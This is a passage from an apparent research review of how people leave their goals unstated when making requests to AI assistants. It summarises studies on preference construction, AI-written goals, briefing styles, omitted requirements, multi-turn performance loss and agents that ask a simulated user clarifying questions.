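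The request an AI system receives is at Taylor's fourth stage. Someone who believes that chatbots are good at summaries may ask for a summary when she needs help deciding how to vote on Thursday. Taylor observed that people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. This is a reason to ask "What is happening on Thursday?" rather than "What should the summary include?", because she only has to describe her situation to answer the first question.

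Nicholas Belkin, Robert Oddy and Helen Brooks developed a related idea in *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982). ASK stands for *anomalous state of knowledge*, in which a person realises that what she knows is inadequate for her problem but cannot specify what would put it right. Retrieval systems of the time looked for the documents that best matched a query. Belkin and his colleagues objected that this treats the query as a description of the missing knowledge, which the person cannot describe. They proposed that systems should start from her account of the problem and work out what knowledge is missing.

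An assistant can therefore ask a precise question too early. If a newcomer to the project does not know that the supplier was nearly replaced two years ago, he can't ask for that history or usefully answer a question about how much of it to include. Context may help here, since the project's files describe the episode and he has never mentioned it in his messages. A system could infer this gap in his knowledge without inferring any goal beyond wanting to do the job. It would go wrong if it treated his request as a choice among options he understood, which is how inverse planning treats an action. He left out the history because he hadn't heard of it, so the system can't infer from the omission whether he wants it.

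### Preferences that form while people answer

Taylor and Belkin both describe a need that exists before the person can express it. Many psychologists go further and argue that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In a well-known example reported in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small win and a bet with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to find out which bet someone prefers, but they produced opposite results.

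If the woman's preference about the summary is constructed in this way, $q$ loses some of its meaning, because there is no settled answer for her reply to match. Her answer then depends partly on how the question is worded. "Should it be short?" draws her attention to her time, while "Should it cover the disputed points?" draws it to the argument she may have to win. She could sincerely say yes to both, even if they conflict. A designer who accepts this view would want a question that makes her consider the main trade-offs before she answers.

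Inference has the same problem, because Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to candidate goals on the assumption that she already has one of them. What she chose last month may reflect how the options were presented then, so a system that uses that choice to infer what she wants in this week's report could mistake an effect of the presentation for a preference. Some training research now allows for change. DiscoverLLM (2026), for example, assumes that users discover and refine their intent during a conversation.

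This view is most plausible for unfamiliar decisions with several competing considerations. Someone who has prepared fifty board papers probably has a stable preference about their length, which both her files and her answers will reveal. The studies by Bond and colleagues fit either account, because students may have been reminded of objectives they already had or may have adopted attractive ones on reading them. The executives' rankings a week later suggest that the objectives lasted, but objectives adopted from a list could also last a week.

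### When AI writes the goal

If people state their goals so incompletely, an AI system might do better by writing the goals for them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal goals in *Optimized but Unowned*. Early in the year, they recruited 470 US adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. After a short explanation of the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), half of the participants wrote three goals for themselves. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on what each person had written, and the participants retyped those goals word for word.

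The AI's goals were better formulated. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored them at 4.69 out of 5 on the SMART criteria, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90. But people cared less about the AI's goals. On seven-point scales, their commitment averaged 4.53, compared with 6.05 for people who wrote their own goals, and their sense of ownership averaged 4.19, compared with 6.22. People with the AI's goals were also less confident of achieving them, although Chi and colleagues had predicted that clearer goals would make people at least as confident.

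Two weeks later, 332 participants returned, in similar numbers from each group. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% reported taking at least one concrete action on two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals the AI had written. People also remembered their own goals more accurately, even though the AI's contained more numbers and deadlines.

Chi and colleagues explain this with *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is one's own. People develop it by putting effort into something, getting to know it well and having control over it, and writing a goal involves all three. In their statistical analysis, differences in ownership accounted for most or all of the gap in commitment, confidence and perceived importance, while differences in SMART quality accounted for none of it. Ownership also accounted for 32% of the gap in action, though the estimate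 was imprecise. People who generally doubted their abilities lost the most ownership, and they may also be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

Another possible explanation is that the AI guessed wrong about what people wanted. It had to choose the goals as well as word them, using only a short account of each person's past year, written in response to prompts that avoided goals. Participants who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves. Asked whether a goal reflected what they truly wanted, participants rated self-written goals 6.30 out of 7 and AI-written goals 4.92. People given a well-written goal they don't want would also report low ownership and do little about it. The ownership analysis cannot separate these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but not how people felt about them. An experiment in which people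 chose their goals and the AI only reworded them would better separate them.

Either explanation is a reason not to let a system infer a goal and set it without involving the person. It may not apply to a draft the person can change, because participants had to copy the AI's text exactly. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and let the AI suggest revisions, but they have not tested this. They also cite an experiment in which people made more progress on career goals with an AI coach than with no support, but no more than with a written questionnaire that had matching reflection questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to answer the questions.

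How far this applies to office work depends on who has to act on the goal. If the assistant is writing a summary for Thursday's vote, the woman does not need to feel motivated by the description of its purpose. But if the goal is for her team to cut its dependence on the supplier by spring, she and her colleagues must pursue it for months. If none of them feels the goal is theirs, it may turn out like the AI-written resolutions.

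### How people brief an AI and a colleague

People also decide how much of a goal to state based on who will read it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at Google DeepMind, where the researchers also work, to choose a project that would take a few months. The participants were mostly software engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of AI tools. Each spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a new human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system, in varying order, then explained the differences in an interview. The researchers described the AI as competent and based on the latest models, then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

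The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, and those for colleagues averaged 175. Both kinds gave the reasons for the project, its goals and what would count as success. For colleagues, participants mostly added only possible directions and open questions, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass. For the AI, all 16 participants specified the outputs in detail, half listed the sources it should use, and many set conditions under which it had to stop and report. A man planning a home renovation told the AI to consult the building department, the planning department and even social media posts. He would have left all of that out for a person, since anyone worth hiring would know where to look.

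Their main reason was that they did not trust AI to work out what they meant. They expected it to follow instructions literally and, when something was unclear, to pick one direction and keep going. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Other reasons had little to do with trust. Colleagues have limited attention and too much detail can insult them, but neither concern applies to an AI, which can take in thousands of files. Some of the extra length therefore reflects consideration for colleagues more than distrust of AI.

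These briefs are close to what Taylor called a compromised need, because their writers adapted them to what they thought the recipient could do. The extra words mostly concerned procedure, which left the system less room to make mistakes but wouldn't necessarily help it handle a situation the writer had not foreseen.

Participants said both their briefs felt complete. The business students' lists are a reason to doubt this, as is one participant's remark that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start. Several participants wanted an AI that would question them while they wrote the brief and challenge bad assumptions.

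Petridis et al. never gave the briefs to an AI or a colleague, so the study cannot show whether the detail was necessary. It records what 16 experienced users at one company believed about models that have since been replaced. The researchers expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models get better at inferring intent.

### Who adds to the goal as work proceeds

A brief contains what someone can say before the work begins. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* examines what happens afterwards by applying a method called CoTrace to 638 conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations, from a public collection, cover programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The known models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and several versions of Gemini up to 2.5, all older than the assistants of late 2026.

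CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome together with the requirements it must meet, arranged in levels. A parent outcome might be a day's itinerary for Manhattan, a child outcome the plan for the afternoon, and a requirement that there should be a rest stop after lunch. Language models split each message into small actions and label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. They then find the requirements stated in the conversation and score how strongly each earlier action influenced them. A direct influence scores 4 or 5 and an indirect one 1 to 3. The contribution of speaker $p$ in role $\rho$ to requirement $r$ is the sum of the scores for that speaker's actions in that role:

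$$M(p,\rho,r)=\sum_{a\in A_p}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{role}(a)=\rho]\;I(a\to r)$$

Here $A_p$ is the set of the speaker's actions and $I(a\to r)$ is the influence of action $a$ on the requirement $r$. One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations by hand and agreed with 92% to 97% of the labels, depending on the step.

Across the four kinds of task, the AI did only 11–26% of the shaping but nearly all of the execution. Its share of the shaping grew as goals became more specific. It rarely shaped parent outcomes, had more influence on child outcomes, and had the most on individual requirements, introducing 33% of them in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In technical work, the requirements it introduced were often constraints and correctness checks that users seldom specified themselves.

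The overall figure probably understates how much the AI affected what people wanted. Suppose the woman reads a draft summary, notices that it skips the penalty clause and asks for the clause to go first. CoTrace would score her request as shaping but would normally label the draft as execution. The draft's influence on her request would then not count towards the AI's share of shaping, even though she might never have made the request without reading the draft.

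Such cases were common. One researcher classified 30 requirements that users had introduced under some indirect influence from the AI. Something the AI had supplied prompted 18 of them, and in 11 of those 18 it was a draft or other work that the user wanted to refine.

The study also compared the chatbots with agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could use tools and did not have to send a message before acting. The agents introduced 5% of the requirements in writing tasks, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. They may not have left more decisions to people than the chatbots did, because CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody puts into words and leaves out decisions an agent makes without stating them.

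People are not always aware of these contributions. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Nine said it showed them something they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but realised that she had not made the "micro decisions". Seeing the scores may have swayed the participants. The method also misses some of what people contribute. Another participant objected that it gave him no credit for the thinking he did when choosing among the AI's suggestions.

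Output did not clearly improve when the AI shaped more of the work. In simulations where Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant, the assistant supplied 70% of the requirements when the user was made vaguer, up from 31%. Yet the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output, so an assistant can fill in everything a vague request leaves out without getting closer to what the person needed.

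### Prompts and drafts

Interviews, logs and laboratory tasks each miss part of what someone wants. The interviews at Google DeepMind reveal why people write as they do, but people can report only the goals and reasons they are aware of. Logs show when a requirement appeared in real work and what came just before it, but they leave out whatever nobody wrote down and cannot show whether the person would have thought of the requirement anyway. Laboratory tasks provide the best evidence about causes because they can compare answers before and after a prompt or assign people to conditions at random. They are less natural, though, since few people tick objectives on a list or retype their own resolutions outside a study.

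All three kinds of evidence suggest that people recognise more than they can recall, so a single open question gives a poor estimate of what elicitation can achieve. In Bond and colleagues' 2010 experiments, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning.

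An assistant could easily use these methods. Besides asking what the summary is for, it could ask whether anything matters about cost, delivery, the supplier relationship or the colleagues who will be in the room. Categories would also suggest fewer answers to her than a list of ready-made goals would. Her answer would probably still be incomplete, since Keeney also asked about categories in the Seagate interviews and each executive supplied only about a third of the final list.

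A draft brings out preferences that no category names. Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI draw them out with rough drafts, either an outline of the whole piece to settle its scope or one finished paragraph to settle its depth and tone. People in CoTrace's logs already use drafts this way. However, Jo and colleagues warn that people may anchor on the first version. Having the person write a sentence about her purpose before she sees the draft might reduce that risk, and would also give her some of the ownership that Chi and colleagues consider very important. None of these studies tested that sequence.

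Ten minutes of prompting and an outline to correct would be excessive for a throwaway summary, but would take little time compared with the months of project work they could redirect if used for a project's brief.

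## Experiments that leave information out of the request

If people leave out about half of what matters to them, the quality of the response depends heavily on whether the system fills the gaps correctly. Researchers can test this by removing something from a complete request and scoring the model's response against the original request. Suppose the woman with Thursday's vote had asked for half a page on the supplier review, with the cost first. An experimenter deletes "with the cost first", gives the rest to a model and checks whether it still puts the cost first. The two requests differ only in the deleted words, so a consistent drop in the score must come from deleting them.

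The size of the drop depends on which words the experimenter deletes. If the review is attached, a model could manage without "on the supplier review", but it would have no way to recover "with the cost first" from the rest of the request.

### What models supply by default

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, used this design on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gathered possible requirements from published prompts, from potential failures listed by a language model, and from the errors of smaller models. Three annotators then marked the requirements they found important. Any requirement with at least one vote could stay, and the final list had 20 per task.

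Each prompt contained 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotating combinations, so every requirement appeared equally often. Yang and colleagues could then compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Python scripts or a language model checked the outputs, and in a sample the language model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all several generations old by late 2026. When the prompt left out a requirement, accuracy on it fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

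The models did best on format, reaching that level in 70.7% of cases. For example, they often put a summary at the top without being told to. They reached that level in 22.9% of cases for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. A summary suits nearly every reader, so a model can include one by default, but it has to recognise which trips need a warning about the weather.

The 41.1% is therefore weak evidence that the models inferred goals. They knew nothing about the developer or the product beyond the prompt, so they mostly met unstated requirements by doing what they do for everybody. In terms of Bayes' rule, they relied on the prior. A model that always puts the recommendation first would suit the woman who has to vote, but not the newcomer, who needs the background.

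These defaults were also unstable. A model might meet an unstated requirement under one prompt and miss it under another, and its accuracy varied more than twice as much across prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Accuracy also changed across model versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when the prompt did not mention them, almost double the share when it did. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Someone who used it for a monthly summary would have seen worse summaries from the same request, and might not have known what to add because she had never needed to ask for skimmable text.

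Stating every requirement isn't a full solution, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models missed others for no obvious reason. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out requirements that a model meets without being told. Their software for choosing which requirements to state raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 3.8% and cut prompt length by more than 40%.

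People seem to be bad at choosing which requirements to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts even when those requirements were left out. The long briefs that participants in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote for AI may also have included much that it didn't need, though newer models may cope better with long lists.

The study is mainly about developers, whose prompts have to work for many users, whereas a person with a single request can look at the result and ask again. Also, somebody had judged the 60 requirements plausible for the task, but no particular user had asked for them.

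### Research questions with a detail removed

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by identifying what people omit from their requests to *deep research agents*, which plan their own searches, read what they find and write long reports with citations. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied.

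This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 final questions, 45% added scope (a period, place, population or field), 37% precise terminology, and 33% preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or a format for the answer. Some added more than one of these.

The researchers shared only the conversations in which the first answer had disappointed them, so the 87% figure does not show how often research questions in general lack something important. The researchers may also have thought of some of the extra information only when they read an answer that lacked it, much as the business students recognised objectives they had not listed.

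Wen and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing tests for research agents, and two of the researchers checked the results. The team gave the complete and the reduced questions to DR Tulu (a model with 8 billion parameters), Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report covered what the complete question called for, from 0 to 1.

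| Test | Agent | Complete question | Scope, terms and preferences removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | −63% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | −65% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.334 | −60% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | −36% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.377 | −28% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.438 | 0.207 | −53% |
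| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | −44% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.214 | −45% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.431 | 0.259 | −40% |

Removing only one kind of information had a smaller effect. Coverage fell significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and test when only the scope was missing, in seven when only the terminology was vague, and in four when only the preferences were missing. Removing preferences may have mattered less partly because of what the scoring rewards, and ResearchQA had only 27 questions with a preference to remove.

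How much a missing detail matters depends on whether the usual interpretation is correct. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its coverage fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. With "moderate-to-severe" removed, DR Tulu still wrote about severe cases, because those are the ones doctors treat with the drug, and it kept its full score.

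The reports' *citation precision*, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, did not change significantly, even when all three kinds of information were missing. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. (Wen and colleagues could not include Tongyi DeepResearch because it doesn't cite its sources.) A reader who checks the references would therefore find nothing unusual, even if the report answers a different question from hers.

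The coverage scores alone don't show that the agents are bad at inferring goals. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", nobody could have told from the question which fungus the person meant. The researchers also didn't test how well human experts would have done. The agents are more at fault for how often they failed to notice the gap. With all three kinds of information removed, they gave no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the test. GPT-5.4 asked a question in 13% to 18% of these runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. Nobody answered the questions, whereas in tests such as LHAW an agent can question a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person and has the missing information.

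To see where the guesses came from, Wen and colleagues traced each word of the agents' searches to the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found, and attributed any remaining words to the model's training. When scope or terminology was missing, the agents drew less on the user's words and, in most cases, more on their own knowledge. With everything removed, they also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but didn't use them more when choosing what to search for next.

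Some of this shift is built into the measure. The search term "tonsillectomy" counts as the user's if it appears in the question, but as the model's own knowledge if the experimenter deletes it and the agent guesses it correctly. The measure shows that the agents had to supply more themselves, but not whether their guesses were good, and the lower coverage suggests that many were bad.

The agents sometimes noticed a gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, these runs lost more coverage than runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and probably did so mostly when the gap was large, so this result is not good evidence against the advice to state assumptions. For example, a question about "a fungus" obviously lacks its subject. DR Tulu explained how it interpreted that question, and its coverage fell from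 0.75 to 0.25, but it would probably have done just as badly without the explanation. The eczema question still looked complete without "moderate-to-severe", so nothing prompted the agent to state an assumption, and little coverage was at stake. Wen and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

The comparison also pools three tests, and the agents stated assumptions much more often in DeepResearch Bench than in the other two. Isolating the effect of stating an assumption would require the same agent to answer the same question with and without one. Even then, coverage would not measure the main benefit, which is that a reader can correct the assumption, and this experiment had no reader.

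### The same request in pieces

In the experiments described so far, the model never received the missing information. In conversation, people often add what they forgot after seeing a first answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can then make full use of it.

In one experiment, researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. The first piece asks only how long he will need to get ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer three hours, when the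 correct answer is five.

A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, such as the rate if the model had asked about it. The conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal. In the conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) explain that a model was scored on its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over a model with a single try. As a control, they also gave models all the pieces at once as a list, to check that the rewording had not lost any information.

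Each of 15 models received every instruction ten times in each format. The strongest included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the information as a list. When they received it one piece at a time, they lost 39% on average, and the strongest models lost about as much as the weaker ones.

Laban and colleagues split this loss into ability and reliability. They measured ability, or *aptitude*, by a model's 90th-percentile score across runs, and *unreliability* by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so in a particular conversation depended largely on chance.

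Forgetting what the user had said did not fully explain the models' failures. In a further test on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the user repeat the earlier pieces of information.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
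| One piece per turn, repeating all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o received the whole instruction in a single message, yet it scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. Something in the earlier conversation lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give complete answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those answers.

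Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues independently replicated the 2025 experiment with 627 instructions. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Comparing Luna's loss directly with the 2025 results would exaggerate the progress. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so some of the apparent improvement must come from differences in procedure. Within the replication, Luna's loss was still almost 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

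Li and colleagues also tested how much harm the models' own earlier answers did. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but results varied widely by task. Software commands improved by 22 points, while code got 13 points worse, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models partly recover on arithmetic problems when they no longer see their past replies. Earlier answers therefore explain some of the loss, but deleting them all is not a good remedy for every task.

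Two other experiments found similar drops on different tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered questions with the help of a document search and scored 5.4 points lower on average when the question came in pieces. Part of the loss arose because the pieces made worse search terms than the full question, even when they contained the same information. In *ToolTurns* (2026), models scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up that depended on the earlier conversation than on an opening request, with a drop of 6.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. However, the model that graded the follow-ups couldn't see some of the earlier evidence, which may account for part of that difference.

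Training may reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training closed most of the gap in five models, although the test had only about 100 instructions per task.

For now, the results suggest a drawback to using a draft to find out what someone wants. The draft helps the woman notice the missing penalty clause, but it also stays in the conversation, where the model may rely on it too much. When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model summarise everything they have asked for and to start a new chat from that summary. If she corrects the summary first, it becomes a *goal statement*, an explicit description of the wanted outcome that she has approved. The model can then use what she learned from the draft without seeing the draft itself.

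Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the loss in real use, because their simulated user always supplied everything needed and never revised its request. On the other hand, few people reveal a request one fact at a time, but when the researchers split requests into two to eight pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two pieces were enough to make the models unreliable.

### What the context could have supplied

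Wen and colleagues' agents could search the web but could not see the user's files. A researcher's draft paper, for example, would probably have shown that she was studying tonsillectomies. An experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to office work because it shortened the request but left the files in place.

GDPval is OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, often with reference files attached, and other experts compared each model's output with a professional's. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing directions to particular data in the files, advice on how to approach the problem and details of the format. Expert graders judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, did worse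 with the shorter prompts and in particular struggled to work out the context.

This result is more worrying than the failure to guess a species of fungus, because GPT-5 could have found some of the missing information by reading the files more carefully. But the researchers also removed information that wasn't part of the goal, such as advice on how to approach a problem, which makes a task easier even for someone who knows exactly what the client wants. The paper reports only the combined effect of these omissions, so we can't tell which of them made GPT-5 do worse.

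It is also unclear which version of the prompts is closer to real requests. The graders considered 89% of the full-length tasks well specified by the standards of their profession and about 8% underspecified, so the shortened prompts may have been unusually sparse. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a real task involves often takes effort. They also left out tasks that require people to communicate with each other or rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

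In all these experiments, the researchers decided what to leave out, and people making real requests choose differently. The woman may not mention Thursday's vote because it is in her calendar and she assumes the assistant can see it. An experimenter who deletes the vote from a self-contained prompt in effect deletes the calendar entry too. For an assistant with good access to her files, these experiments could exaggerate the loss from leaving information out. They may also miss a different kind of loss, because an experimenter can only delete what somebody has already put into words. Someone in the business students' position could not have written the complete request these experiments start from.

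Researchers could measure what context contributes by giving a model the same shortened request with and without the person's files. If the files recovered most of the score lost by shortening the request, the model would have little need to ask the person for the missing information.

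## Tests of agents that can ask a simulated user

Some of Wen and colleagues' agents asked questions, but nobody answered them, so the experiment could not measure how much answers would have helped. Researchers can measure this with a simulated user, which has the complete request while the agent gets a shortened version and a tool for asking the user questions. They can then compare how often the agent completes the task with the full request, with the shortened request alone, and with the shortened request plus the chance to ask questions.

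### Removing something that matters

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that the data company Scale AI released that February. The researchers started from three existing tests of agents. In MCP-Atlas, agents complete tasks by choosing among many software tools. In TheAgentCompany, they do simulated office work at a software firm, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real code.

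A language model first splits each request into pieces. It labels each piece as the deliverable, a constraint on how to do the work, an input such as a file, or background knowledge such as jargon. (LHAW's own labels for deliverables and background are "goal" and "context", both in a much narrower sense than a person's purpose or everything a system can see.) The model then scores how badly the task would fail without the piece and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The priority for removal is

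$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

The name of an output file gets the highest priority, 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and nothing else reveals the right one. The name of an input file gets at most 0.5 because an agent may find the file by listing the folder.

Next, the model deletes one or two pieces and tidies the grammar, with mixed success. In one spreadsheet formatting task, the original instruction was to centre all values horizontally in their cells. After the deletion, the instruction was to make sure all values were in their cells, which no real person would ask for.

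Finally, Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened request to see whether the gap mattered. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeeded. This test is more convincing than asking annotators whether a request looks incomplete, because a request can look vague and still give an agent everything it needs.

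They discarded cases in which the deletion had produced a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out as written. Discarding these cases makes sense in a test of whether agents notice gaps, but it excludes a common kind of failure. The woman who needs half a page for a vote but writes only "summarise this report" has also made a request that looks complete.

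The finished test has 285 shortened requests: 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

### How much the answers recovered

GPT-4.1 simulated the user. It had both versions of the request and a list of the deleted details, and it could reveal only those details. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 100% of tasks when it had the full request, 47% when parts of the request were missing, and 78% when parts were missing but it could ask a simulated user. The results below are for four of the five models, all working from incomplete requests.

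| Model | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | Passed, no user | Passed, with user | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | Passed, no user | Passed, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0% | 73% | 72% |

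The models differed most on code. GPT-5.2 asked in four out of five attempts and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked, and it did not reliably find the missing details in the code either. On the 31 coding tasks with outcome-critical gaps, its pass rate was 96% with the full request, 45% with the gap and 48% when it could ask. GPT-5.2's pass rate on the same tasks fell from 72% to 0% with the gap and returned to 71% when it could ask, so the simulated user had answers that Sonnet could have used.

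Pu and colleagues gave each agent the question tool and a warning that the task "may be missing critical information". The rates of asking, including GPT-5.2's 97%, are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would ask without a warning. Gemini 3 Flash did not ask even with one. The warning may also have made agents more careful overall, in which case not all of the gains came from the answers.

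The kind of information missing also made a difference. On MCP-Atlas, Opus passed 36.7% of tasks with a constraint missing, 40.8% with an input missing, 42.3% with part of the deliverable missing and 91.7% with background missing. The first three results are too close to rank, since each comes from about 50 tasks, and on SWE-Bench Pro missing deliverables did the most harm. The background result comes from only 12 tasks. It is plausible, since a language model's general training covers a lot of jargon, but LHAW's definition of background also includes a company's own rules, such as how it pays overtime, which that training can't cover.

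In coding, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that answers recovered most of the performance that stronger models lost when details were missing. It used 500 real reports of software problems, which GPT-4o rewrote as short summaries without most of the detail. In one condition, the agent had to question a simulated user who had the original report. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku solved up to 80% as many, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

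The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then used about four questions to learn what they had not found there. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed six questions to learn about as much, partly because it asked for details it could have found in the code. Reading the context first therefore made the questions better, which is a reason to treat inference and asking as steps in one process.

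Being able to ask questions did not bring most models back to the results they got with full requests in either test. In LHAW, this was partly because agents asked about the wrong things or stopped too early. A language model that reviewed the attempts judged that agents had asked too little in 26% of attempts with a question and in 48% of failed attempts with a question.

### Why the drop does not measure everyday losses

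Both the 100% and the 47% depend on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, so the fall does not necessarily mean that leaving out a detail or two halves an agent's usefulness in general.

The 100% follows from how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept an MCP-Atlas task only if Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each passed it at least once in three attempts. Some of those passes were probably lucky, so new attempts at the full requests would likely have scored lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three models used for selection had also passed every task, yet their published scores with full requests are between 88% and 96%. Pu and colleagues called a gap outcome-critical because agents had failed, but some of those agents may just have been unlucky and might have succeeded on another try without asking anything.

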